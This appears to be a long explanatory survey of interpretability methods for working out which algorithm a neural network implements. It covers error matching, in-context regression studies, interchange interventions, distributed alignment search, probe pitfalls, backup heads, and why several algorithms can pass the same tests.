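The remedy is similar to the one for correlated targets. A researcher can measure κ between the network and each rival algorithm on inputs where the rivals are predicted to fail differently, then compare these values instead of checking whether each is above 0. In arithmetic, this means using expressions of the same length, since any faulty algorithm does worse on longer ones.

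Networks that rarely fail pose the opposite problem. The GPT-2 network that added three numbers made no errors on any of its 1,000 possible inputs, so there are no mistakes to analyze. If two systems are each 99% accurate on 1,000 inputs, each makes only ten mistakes, and one more shared mistake raises κ by about 0.1.

Researchers can make a network err more often by giving it longer inputs, adding noise or testing it at an earlier stage of training, but it may not use the same algorithm under those conditions. If a network adds up short expressions correctly and guesses on long ones, its mistakes on the long ones show how it guesses rather than how it adds.

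### How transformers solve regression problems

A network's errors can help distinguish between algorithms when decoding can't, as a dispute about linear regression shows. A transformer receives examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, followed by a new x, and has to predict its y. In each prompt, y = w · x for a new hidden vector w. The network's weights stay fixed, so it has to compute w, or something equivalent, as it processes the prompt. This is called in-context learning.

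If X is the matrix whose rows are the example inputs, y is the vector of their outputs and S = XᵀX, the standard methods are:

- Least squares calculates w = S⁻¹Xᵀy directly.
- Ridge regression calculates w = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where λ > 0 pulls w toward zero.
- Gradient descent starts with w = 0 and repeats w ← w − η(Sw − Xᵀy), where η is the step size.
- Newton's method improves an estimate M of S⁻¹ by repeating M ← 2M − MSM, then calculates w = MXᵀy.

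*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared a transformer's predictions with several of these methods, especially on prompts with fewer examples than w has entries, because many values of w then fit the examples and different methods choose different ones. A 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares, which picks the shortest w that fits. It agreed much less closely with a single gradient step or with averaging the nearest examples.

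The best-matching algorithm depended on the noise and the network's depth. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the transformer matched ridge regression with the optimal λ for that amount of noise. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Ridge regression best matched networks with two to four layers, and least squares best matched those with eight or more.

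These comparisons show which solution the network approaches, but not which algorithm it uses, because gradient descent and Newton's method both converge to the least-squares solution, even when there are too few examples for a unique fit.

Akyürek and colleagues therefore also fitted probes. Xᵀy became decodable at around layer 7 and the least-squares w at around layer 12. Nonlinear probes decoded both better than linear ones did. As a control, they trained another transformer on prompts that all shared the same w, so estimating w from each prompt was unnecessary. Probes recovered the quantities much less accurately from this transformer.

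The order fits a network that computes w from Xᵀy, but every method in the list does that. To tell the methods apart, a probe would need to target something only one of them computes, such as Newton's successive estimates of S⁻¹.

### Matching errors layer by layer

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the methods' errors before they converge. They used a 12-layer transformer, with 20 entries in w and up to 40 examples per prompt. Their procedure had three steps:

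1. Fit a new output layer to each layer's hidden states, which gives 12 sets of predictions. (This is a linear probe for the answer.)
2. List each layer's errors across a prompt, and do the same for each method after every number of steps.
3. For each layer, find the number of steps at which the method's errors are most similar to the layer's, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

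Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer matched about three more iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

The arithmetic behind the two methods explains these curves. Suppose one gradient step leaves a share e of the correct answer missing in some direction. Each further step multiplies the missing share by e, so after k steps it is eᵏ. A Newton iteration squares the missing share, so k iterations starting from e reduce it to e raised to the power 2ᵏ. Three Newton iterations therefore reduce the missing share as much as multiplying the number of gradient steps by eight.

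A close match at one layer would not have told the methods apart, because a researcher can usually find some number of gradient steps that fits. Gradient descent matched the later layers about as well as Newton's method did, but the number of steps it needs grows quickly from layer to layer, which counts against it.

The researchers also made the problem harder, but only for gradient descent. When the data vary much more in some directions than in others, a step size small enough for the large directions makes very slow progress in the small ones. If e starts at 0.99 in the slowest direction, reducing it to 0.001 takes about 690 gradient steps but only 10 Newton iterations. On such data, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, while the transformer matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, as it had on ordinary data.

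They also compared errors on an LSTM trained for the same task. When they tested it on examples that it had already seen in the prompt, it did better on recent ones than on early ones. Newton's method treats all examples alike, so they concluded that the LSTM was closer to a form of gradient descent that uses one example at a time, even though its overall error resembled that of Newton's method stopped after five iterations.

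Fu and colleagues don't claim that transformers run Newton's method in particular, because BFGS, another second-order method (one that uses curvature as well as slope), gave a similar straight line. They conclude that transformers approximate some second-order method, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### Later replies

The gradient-descent and second-order views are closer than their names suggest. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), an early statement of the gradient-descent view, reported that simplified transformers with several layers beat the same number of plain gradient steps. The transformers matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proved that GD++ is a second-order method.

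Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, found the same update by examining the weights of simplified transformers. One part evens out the data across directions, much as Newton's method does, and the other resembles a gradient step. The extracted rule reproduced the hidden states at every layer with a mean squared difference below 0.0006. Since the update has features of both methods, whether to call these networks' algorithm gradient descent or Newton's method is partly a question of naming.

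The network's design also matters. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) studies simplified transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. It proves that, under some restrictions on the weights, the best such network runs gradient descent with a fixed rescaling of the directions. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that training a simplified transformer on a simpler regression task mainly produced the exact formula instead of gradient steps. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), notes that gradient descent carries out the division in that formula implicitly, by repeated multiplication and addition.

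Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, used errors to argue that standard transformers run neither method. If they did, adding layers should keep reducing the error. Their transformers at first improved faster than gradient descent, as Fu and colleagues had found, but those with 64 layers were hardly more precise than those with 32. The mean squared error stopped falling at around 10⁻⁸, about a million times higher than gradient descent can reach.

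In another test, the outputs in the prompts were ten times larger than in training. Least squares, gradient descent and Newton's method would all make predictions ten times larger, so their squared errors should grow about a hundredfold at most. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸.

Liu and colleagues concluded that standard transformers don't learn these algorithms as numerical analysts define them. This rules out an exact implementation, but not the weaker claim that the middle layers approximate a second-order method on data like that used in training. The transformer may do something else with numbers larger than any it was trained on.

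In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues altered one or more examples in a prompt to force a chosen wrong answer, then gave the same prompt to other solvers. Prompts that caused errors in a solver running one gradient step didn't do so in standard transformers, and prompts transferred poorly between transformers and least squares. They also transferred poorly between large transformers that differed only in their random seed, but well between small ones.

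The researchers suggest that large transformers with the same design and training may learn different algorithms. The networks could instead approximate the same algorithm with different small imperfections, which such prompts may exploit. The comparison also left out Newton's method stopped after a few iterations, the candidate that Fu and colleagues' results favor. Running the layer-by-layer comparison on several of these transformers would help decide between the two explanations, since different algorithms should match different numbers of steps at each layer.

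## How do interventions test what decoding suggests?

A wrong number halfway through a calculation can lead to different final answers under different algorithms. An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's hidden state with the same part from another input, so a researcher can cause such an error instead of waiting for one.

### Swapping a number in the middle of a sum

Suppose the GRU from the arithmetic study is working out (5 − (2 − 3)), which equals 6, and a researcher wants to know what it holds after the word "2". At that point the cumulative algorithm holds a running total of 3, and the recursive algorithm holds a current result of 2, with the 5 on its stack. The test has five steps:

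1. Run the network on another expression, the source, up to the matching word, and store the hidden state.
2. Run the network on (5 − (2 − 3)), the base, up to "2" and pause it.
3. Take the part of the hidden state that seems to hold the candidate algorithm's number, and replace it with the same part of the stored state.
4. Let the network read the remaining words, "− 3 ) )", and record its answer.
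5. Make the same replacement in the candidate algorithm, and check whether the answers match.

If the source is (9 − (2 − 3)), the running total changes from 3 to 7, so the cumulative algorithm adds the remaining 3 and gets 10. The recursive algorithm's current result is 2 in both expressions, so its answer stays at 6. If the source is (5 − (4 − 3)), both algorithms predict 4, so the pair can't distinguish them.

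| Source | Cumulative prediction | Recursive prediction | Answer if the whole hidden state changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9 − (2 − 3)) | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| (5 − (4 − 3)) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (9 − (4 − 3)) | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| (9 + (4 − 3)) | 16 | 4 | 10 |

The last column shows how replacing too much of the hidden state can mislead. A GRU's hidden state contains everything it has kept from the words so far, so if a researcher replaces all 15 units, the network finishes the source's beginning with the base's ending, whichever algorithm it runs. With the first three sources, the answer matches the cumulative prediction, so a recursive network could seem to run the cumulative algorithm. The fourth source avoids this because its first operator is different. Swapping only the running total leaves the base's mode in place, which gives 16. All three predictions then differ from each other and from 6, the answer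 if the swap has no effect.

With one variable and n inputs, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that turn out as predicted, is

IIA = (1/n²) · Σ_b Σ_s [network's answer = algorithm's answer]

where b is the base, s is the source, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small logic network with four possible inputs and two intermediate variables, which makes 32 swaps. The network answers all four inputs correctly, but six swaps fail, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. Further training on such swaps raised its IIA to 100% without changing its ordinary answers. This is another way to make networks with a known algorithm for calibrating probes.

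Swaps for which both algorithms predict the same answer raise both IIA scores. If the predictions match on half the swaps, and the network perfectly follows one algorithm, the other will still have an IIA of at least 0.5. Researchers should therefore compare IIA on swaps where the predictions differ. The GRU's answers are only approximate, so they would also need to allow a small error or check which prediction is closer.

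A low IIA can mean that the network follows the candidate on only some inputs, as in the combined causal models of Pîslar and colleagues. A high IIA also has limits. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA compares only the final answers after a swap, not the algorithm's inner workings. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines the separate question of whether several algorithms can pass.

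### Searching for the part to swap

The third step assumes that the researcher knows which part of the hidden state to replace. Single units are often the wrong choice, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a network that computes "p and q", where each is 0 or 1. Its two hidden units are

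H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ is above 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. But if we replace H₁ on the input (0, 1) with its value from (1, 1), the sum is only 1.54 and the network answers "false". An algorithm that holds p separately would answer "true".

The network does hold p separately, though not in a single unit. The combination 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂ equals p, up to rounding, and the combination at right angles to it equals q. Every swap along these directions succeeds.

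Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses a hidden state and a number of directions k, then swaps with

h_new = h_b + R Rᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Here h_b and h_s are the hidden states for the base and the source, and the k columns of R are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The search starts with random directions and adjusts R over many swaps to reduce the difference between the network's outputs and the candidate's predictions, while the network's weights stay frozen. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. A probe, by contrast, is fitted without regard to how the network uses the variable. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) applies DAS at individual time steps of a sequence, as a test on the GRU would require.

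Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on networks that judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both "true", because in the first both pairs match and in the second neither does. They compared three candidates:

| What the candidate holds | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 |
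| The identity of the first object | 0.55 |

These scores come from the pairs used in the search, so they may be slightly too high, but the third candidate is clearly worse. The first two are compatible, because a network that holds both relations also holds the first.

A successful swap can also mislead when a network stores the inputs to a variable together but not the variable itself. In a second experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a part that seemed to hold whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second search inside that part found a way to swap the identity of one word alone, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The model had stored the two words there but not yet their relation. The same search in the matching-pairs network did no better than chance, so that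 network does seem to store the relation itself.

DAS also needs baselines, because a search through enough directions can find some that work by luck. Geiger and colleagues couldn't raise IIA above chance on small untrained networks, but they could on untrained networks whose hidden layer was far larger than the input.

### Decoded but not passed on

Darade and Thorat provide the most direct test of whether a network uses the intermediate variables that probes find. They trained transformers to pick out one digit of a number written in another base. The input gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D, counted from the right starting at 0. For N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 6, because 100 = 6 × 16 + 4. In general,

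digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and "mod B" takes the remainder after division by B. The formula suggests an algorithm that computes Bᴰ, then the quotient N/Bᴰ, then the rounded quotient, and finally the answer.

On combinations of number and base that were absent from training, three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% correct. Linear probes could decode every step of the formula:

| Quantity | Where probes decoded it best | R² | R² from the raw inputs |
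|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | At D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/Bᴰ | At D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Rounded quotient | At D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | At the output, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities even appear in the right order. But probes on untrained networks decoded some of the intermediate variables almost as well. At the best layer, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained baseline and a perfect score for Bᴰ and 89% for the answer, but only 33% for the quotients.

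If the networks run this algorithm, the output positions should read the quotient from D's position, where it is most decodable. Darade and Thorat first blocked the output positions from attending to D's position at some layers:

| Blocked layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0 to 1 | 73.08% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85% |
| All ten | 32.06% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |

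The output depends mainly on information read in layer 1, before the quotients are most decodable. This counts against the staged algorithm but doesn't rule it out, because probes could already decode the quotients fairly well at that point. Blocking a route also shows only that something on it matters, not what that something is.

The researchers therefore swapped the information that passes from D's position to the output positions. They ran a second input, the donor, and let the original input's output positions read from the donor's D position at every layer, leaving the original hidden states at D unchanged. Suppose the original input is N = 100, B = 16, D = 1, with the answer 6, and the donor has N = 200. If the output positions read the quotient from D's position, they should receive 12.5 instead of 6.25, and the answer should change to 12.

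| What differs in the donor | Network keeps its original answer | Network gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number N | 100% | 0% |
| Base B | 100% | 0% |
| Digit position D | 0% | 99.84% |

So the output uses only the digit position from there, not anything that depends on the number or the base. Swapping at layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer 67.63% of the time when D differed, so layer 1 carries much of this information but not all.

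A search for the attention routes that the networks need gave a similar result. The networks still got 93.40% right with about 28% of the possible connections between positions. On these routes, N, B and D reached the output positions mostly separately.

Darade and Thorat conclude only that the route from D to the output doesn't carry the quotients. The output positions could still compute the formula themselves, but the researchers didn't analyze that part of the computation. They suggest that the quotients may appear at D as a by-product of the transformer applying the same weights at every position. Weights that help combine the inputs at the output may produce similar quantities elsewhere.

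Comparing decoding accuracy would probably not have revealed this. A rival algorithm that keeps the inputs separate until the end has only N, B and D as its variables before that point. A probe might well decode those accurately too, so the two algorithms would score about the same.

### How Alpaca checks a price

Interventions can also rank several candidate algorithms. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability at Scale* with Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca had to say "yes" only if an item's price fell within a given range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and it was right 85% of the time.

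They wrote down four algorithms that would solve the task and used a version of DAS that also learns how many directions each variable needs:

| What the candidate holds | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
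| The two limits as a single range | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Random directions score this high because many swaps shouldn't change a yes-or-no answer, so a swap that does nothing often passes. Alpaca's own mistakes limit IIA to roughly 0.85, although a swap occasionally corrects one. The raw scores therefore understate the differences between the candidates. The midpoint candidate covers 40% of the distance from its baseline to 0.85 and the range candidate covers 48%, while both boundary candidates cover all of it.

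Wu and colleagues then tested whether the directions worked in new settings. Directions found with the limits 5.49 and 8.49 had an IIA of 0.95 with the limits 2.51 and 5.51. IIA was 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the instruction, or when the answers were "True" and "False". In an untrained model, the search found directions with an IIA of up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but their IIA fell to 0 in every new setting.

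This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with the limits. It doesn't distinguish between the first two candidates, because both include the check against the lower limit. Wu and colleagues warn that a failed search wouldn't prove an algorithm is absent, since the model could store its variables in a nonlinear format or use an algorithm that nobody proposed.

### How Llama adds months

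Newer work has used DAS where decoding had suggested the wrong algorithm. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" A modular algorithm would move six places around a circle of 12 months. A plain-addition algorithm would compute 6 + 8 = 14, then convert 14 to February.

The modular algorithm looked more likely at first. Probes show that the model arranges the months in a circle at the word "August", and small transformers trained on modular addition calculate with such circles.

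Swaps at the last position of the question showed where the model combines its inputs. Just before the feedforward step in layer 18, the researchers could swap the starting month, with an IIA of nearly 100%. Just after that step, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and they could swap the answer instead. But probes couldn't reliably find a circle of answer months at that position until layers 22 to 25, so the model doesn't seem to use one to do the addition.

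The decisive test swapped parts of the hidden state between different tasks. "Six months after August" and "one month after January" both lead to February. A modular algorithm holds the same value for both, while plain addition holds 14 for the first and 2 for the second. The researchers took the part of the hidden state that holds the result and moved it from month questions into ordinary sums such as "3 + 5 =". The model then gave the sum that plain addition predicts more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month, and month questions with the same answer but different sums produced different numbers.

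Swaps in the other direction turned sums into the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own.

The swaps also showed where some of the model's mistakes occurred. On month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the swaps showed that it had computed the right sum but then failed to convert it into a month.

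Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do much of the addition. Zeroing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that feedforward step left it at 86%. These results cover only one model and only counting forward, and Feucht and colleagues don't explain how the model converts a sum into a month. The success rates of the swaps also don't rule out another process alongside plain addition.

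At layer 18, probes trained on ordinary sums also found repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the month questions, as expected from plain addition. Comparing decoding accuracy at the position and layer where the model does the adding would have favored the right algorithm, while the circle at "August" shows only how the model represents its input.

### Probe directions that don't steer

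A quicker test than DAS is to shift the hidden state along a direction a probe has already found, such as the one for the GRU's running total. If the answer doesn't change, the network may not use the variable, or the probe may have found a poor direction.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how the second case arises. For each main direction in which the hidden states vary, a linear probe learns the weight

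weight = c / (v + λ/n)

where v is the variance along that direction, c is its covariance with the target, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary linear probe has λ = 0, so it can give an enormous weight to a direction that hardly varies. Suppose the target has variance 1:

| | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ/n = 0.1 |
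|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction the network uses | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Direction it ignores | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

Including the direction that the network ignores raises the probe's R² only from 0.64 to 0.65. But a probe trained without a penalty points 88° away from the direction the network uses, so pushing activations along the probe's direction has almost no effect.

Emneby and colleagues found this pattern when they decoded people's birth years from Llama-2-7B. They took two people and swapped their hidden states' values along a single direction, then measured how far the model's answer was from the second person's decade of birth. Without the swap, the error was 13.7.

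| How they found the direction | R² for birth year | Error after the swap | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.93 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.75 | 7.1 | 26° |
| DAS | 0.31 | 6.4 | 0° |

The direction with the highest R² had no useful effect on the answer, while the most effective direction had the lowest R². These R² values come from the data used to fit the directions. On unseen people, the penalized probe decoded better than the ordinary one, so a held-out test would have given reason to doubt the ordinary probe. The same test would not have helped on a second, much smaller transformer, where the ordinary probe was still about ten times more precise on unseen sequences but barely affected the output.

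They recommend choosing the penalty by its effect in interventions instead of by decoding accuracy. Their results also mean that if pushing activations along an ordinary probe's direction fails to change the network's behavior, this is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the variable. A researcher comparing two algorithms should try penalized probes or DAS before drawing that conclusion, and use the same methods on both algorithms' variables.

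Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that does affect behavior. The probe predicts whether Gemma-2-9B will call a statement true or false. The researchers broke the hidden state into thousands of simpler features and ranked them twice, once by their share in the probe's direction and once by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high in both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. On statements that the researchers hadn't used for the rankings, the difference persisted but was smaller, with 12% of answers changing for features that ranked high in both and 8.5% for those that ranked high only for the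 probe.

An intervention that changes behavior also needs a control task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied two models that interpret and generate images. Probes could decode spatial information from the pathway for interpreting images, but removing directions from that pathway damaged the models' abilities in general. Removing a single direction from the pathway for generating images lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 17 points more than on logic questions in one model, and 8 points more in the other. If the researchers had tested only spatial questions, both removals might have looked like evidence that the models used that spatial information.

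### Swaps that create unnatural states

Swapping part of one hidden state into another can produce a state that the network would never reach on its own, and we may learn little about how the network normally works from its response to that state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swaps can easily produce such states. For example, if a network's hidden states fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the center.

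They also built a small network in which an intervention gives the expected answer and so seems to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses. The network has three hidden units and answers "A" if any of them is active. The first two detect class A, and the third is never active on a real input. A researcher might try to turn a class B state into a class A state by adding the average difference between the classes. For one of the two class B inputs, the network then answers "A", but only because the change activated the third unit.

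Swapping in an unnatural state is still a fair test of what the later layers do as a whole if those layers are unaffected by the difference between that state and a natural one. But a change that looks harmless in one context can alter the network's answer in another, and nobody can test every context.

Grant and colleagues propose adding a second training objective to DAS that pulls each swapped state toward the average of natural states in which the variables have the intended values. When they repeated the Alpaca experiment, a weak pull made the swapped states more natural without lowering IIA. On artificial data, it also helped the directions DAS found work on classes left out of the search. They caution that staying closer to natural states makes interference from hidden mechanisms less likely but doesn't rule it out.

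In arithmetic, choosing suitable sources removes part of the problem. After two numbers from −10 to 10, the running total can't be above 20, so a source with a running total of 45 would be a poor choice. The swap from (9 + (4 − 3)) is safer because it gives the network a running total of 13 with the mode minus, a combination that also occurs naturally in (9 − (−4 − 3)).

### Backup routes

An intervention can also fail because another part of the network makes up for the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this self-repair in language models with the equation y = x + f. If f is normally 0 but supplies the missing value whenever someone removes x, y doesn't change, so x appears irrelevant even though it normally produces the whole output.

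In a well-known example, GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate.

To find such backups, they measured the effect of removing each other head, both with the three main heads in place and without them. A backup matters much more when the main heads are gone. Ranking heads by this increase placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. When they instead began by removing three other heads that were equally important to the model's behavior, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond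 specifically to the loss of the three main heads.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a different explanation, in which no component switches on. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later one, which the paper calls a counterweight, always subtracts 60% of whatever the first adds. Removing the first component takes away 5 but also ends the subtraction of 3, so the score falls by only 2.

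The two explanations predict different responses to a partial change. A backup that switches on should do little until most of the signal has gone, while a counterweight should respond in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps in four language models, and 68 of the 81 later components they tested responded linearly. Of these, 52 were counterweights. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit also responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. In these cases, much of the apparent repair seems to have been present before the signal was changed.

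In either case, deleting something understates its importance. A swap is less prone to the first problem because it supplies a different value instead of removing the signal, but a second copy of the variable can still interfere. Suppose a transformer computes (5 − (2 − 3)) by storing the running total of 3 in two places and averaging the two copies. Changing one copy to 7 moves the answer from 6 to 8, not to the predicted 10. This counts as a failure under IIA, even though the network uses the running total. Recording how far the answer moved, and then swapping both copies together, would reveal the mistake.

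## Can two algorithms both pass the intervention tests?

Two algorithms can both pass, and in small networks they often do. A failed swap counts against an algorithm, but more than one algorithm can get a perfect score.

### Testing every formula on a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check exhaustively. A typical one had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs A and B is true. They then listed all 56 formulas that build XOR from "and", "or" and "not" up to a fixed depth. For each formula, they tried to match its intermediate variables to groups of hidden units and measured the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

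In one of these networks, four of the 56 formulas reached perfect IIA. Two of them used the same hidden units:

| Hidden unit | (A or B) and not (A and B) | not ((A and B) or not (A or B)) |
|---|---|---|
| First | not (A and B) | A and B |
| Second | A or B | not (A or B) |

Suppose both inputs are false, and an experimenter replaces the second unit's value with its value from an input where only A is true. Under the left-hand formula, "A or B" becomes true while "not (A and B)" stays true, so the answer should be true. Under the right-hand formula, "not (A or B)" becomes false while "A and B" stays false, so the answer should again be true. No swap can distinguish the formulas, because each variable in one is the negation of a variable in the other. Méloux and colleagues list them as separate algorithms, although they differ only in which activations count as "true".

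Other ties are more substantial. One occurs in a network built by hand. Its first layer has three units, which compute "A or B", "A and B", and A. Its second layer has two units: U, which is A minus "A and B", and V, which is "A or B" minus A. The network outputs "true" if U + V is above 0.5.

| A, B | A or B | A and B | U | V | U + V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
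| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher proposes that the network checks for "A or B" and rules out "A and B". Another proposes that it checks for "A without B" (U) and "B without A" (V), and answers "true" if it finds either. There are 16 pairs of inputs for each of the four variables, and all 64 swaps give the predicted answer, so both algorithms have an IIA of 1.

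Comparing decoding accuracy wouldn't settle this either. A linear probe can read all four variables perfectly from the first layer. From the second layer it can read only U and V, because the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same state there. So decoding accuracy is the same for both algorithms in the first layer, but higher for the second algorithm in the second layer.

Both researchers' claims about what the network holds are true. The network computes the first pair of variables and uses them to compute the second pair, so a longer description would include both pairs. Either researcher would be wrong only if they claimed that their proposal was the network's only algorithm.

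### How the number of explanations varies

In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested just two algorithms. Both had perfect matches, and there were 159 different ways to assign their variables to hidden units.

The number of perfect assignments grew quickly with network size, from a median of 8 with two units per hidden layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further. The reduction fits the researchers' expectation that a network computing more functions has less room for spare copies. Adding noise to the training inputs made no significant difference.

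These totals overstate how badly the test separates algorithms. Networks with three units per layer had an average of about 10 perfect assignments but only 2.7 algorithms, and in the example above the test ruled out 52 of the 56 formulas. Much of the ambiguity is about where a network holds a variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) formally separates that question from which algorithm the network implements, because a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention even when it is still unclear which part of the network represents which variable.

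The ambiguity is far worse without swaps. Méloux and colleagues also tried a common alternative that first looks for a smaller part of the network that computes XOR by itself, then labels its units with logical operations that fit their activations. In the network with 159 assignments, they found 85 such parts with an average of 536 consistent labelings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

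Nobody can run an exhaustive search like this on a language model. The researchers found 3,209 working sub-networks in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so larger networks can still have the problem. Language models' much greater size should increase the number of explanations, but they also learn many more tasks, which should reduce it.

### An alignment map that can do anything

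The searches above matched variables to whole units, while distributed alignment search (DAS) matches them to directions in the hidden state. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function φ. To make a swap, an experimenter would apply φ to the hidden states of the base and the source, replace some of the base's transformed coordinates with the source's, and apply the inverse φ⁻¹ to get a new hidden state.

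They proved that with no further limit on φ, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that meets five conditions:

- One can list the possible inputs one after another, as one can with texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that would lead the network to give it.
- The network has enough layers and units to give every variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
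- The network solves the task.

None of these conditions concerns how the network gets its answers.

The proof constructs a suitable φ layer by layer. Consider a network that adds three numbers, with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source:

1. Choose φ so that each coordinate, on its own, identifies the whole input. This is possible because a single real number can encode any item on a list. The coordinate assigned to x+y then determines x+y, but it determines y+z just as well.
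2. If nobody makes a swap, φ⁻¹ simply undoes φ, and the network gives its usual answer.
3. A swap combines one coordinate from (4, 5, 9) with the other coordinates from (1, 2, 3). No real input produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused hidden state.
4. To match left-first addition, send it to a state that makes the network answer 12. To match right-first addition, send it to one that makes the network answer 15.

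The third condition ensures that such states exist, and there are enough of them for every combination to have its own. Both algorithms therefore pass every swap on the same network. φ⁻¹ combines the swapped value with the rest of the input, and the network only outputs the number that the map has already determined.

Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that many people expected requiring the right causes and effects to solve this. The theorem shows that a requirement about interventions isn't enough if the mapping is unrestricted.

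### Perfect scores on untrained networks

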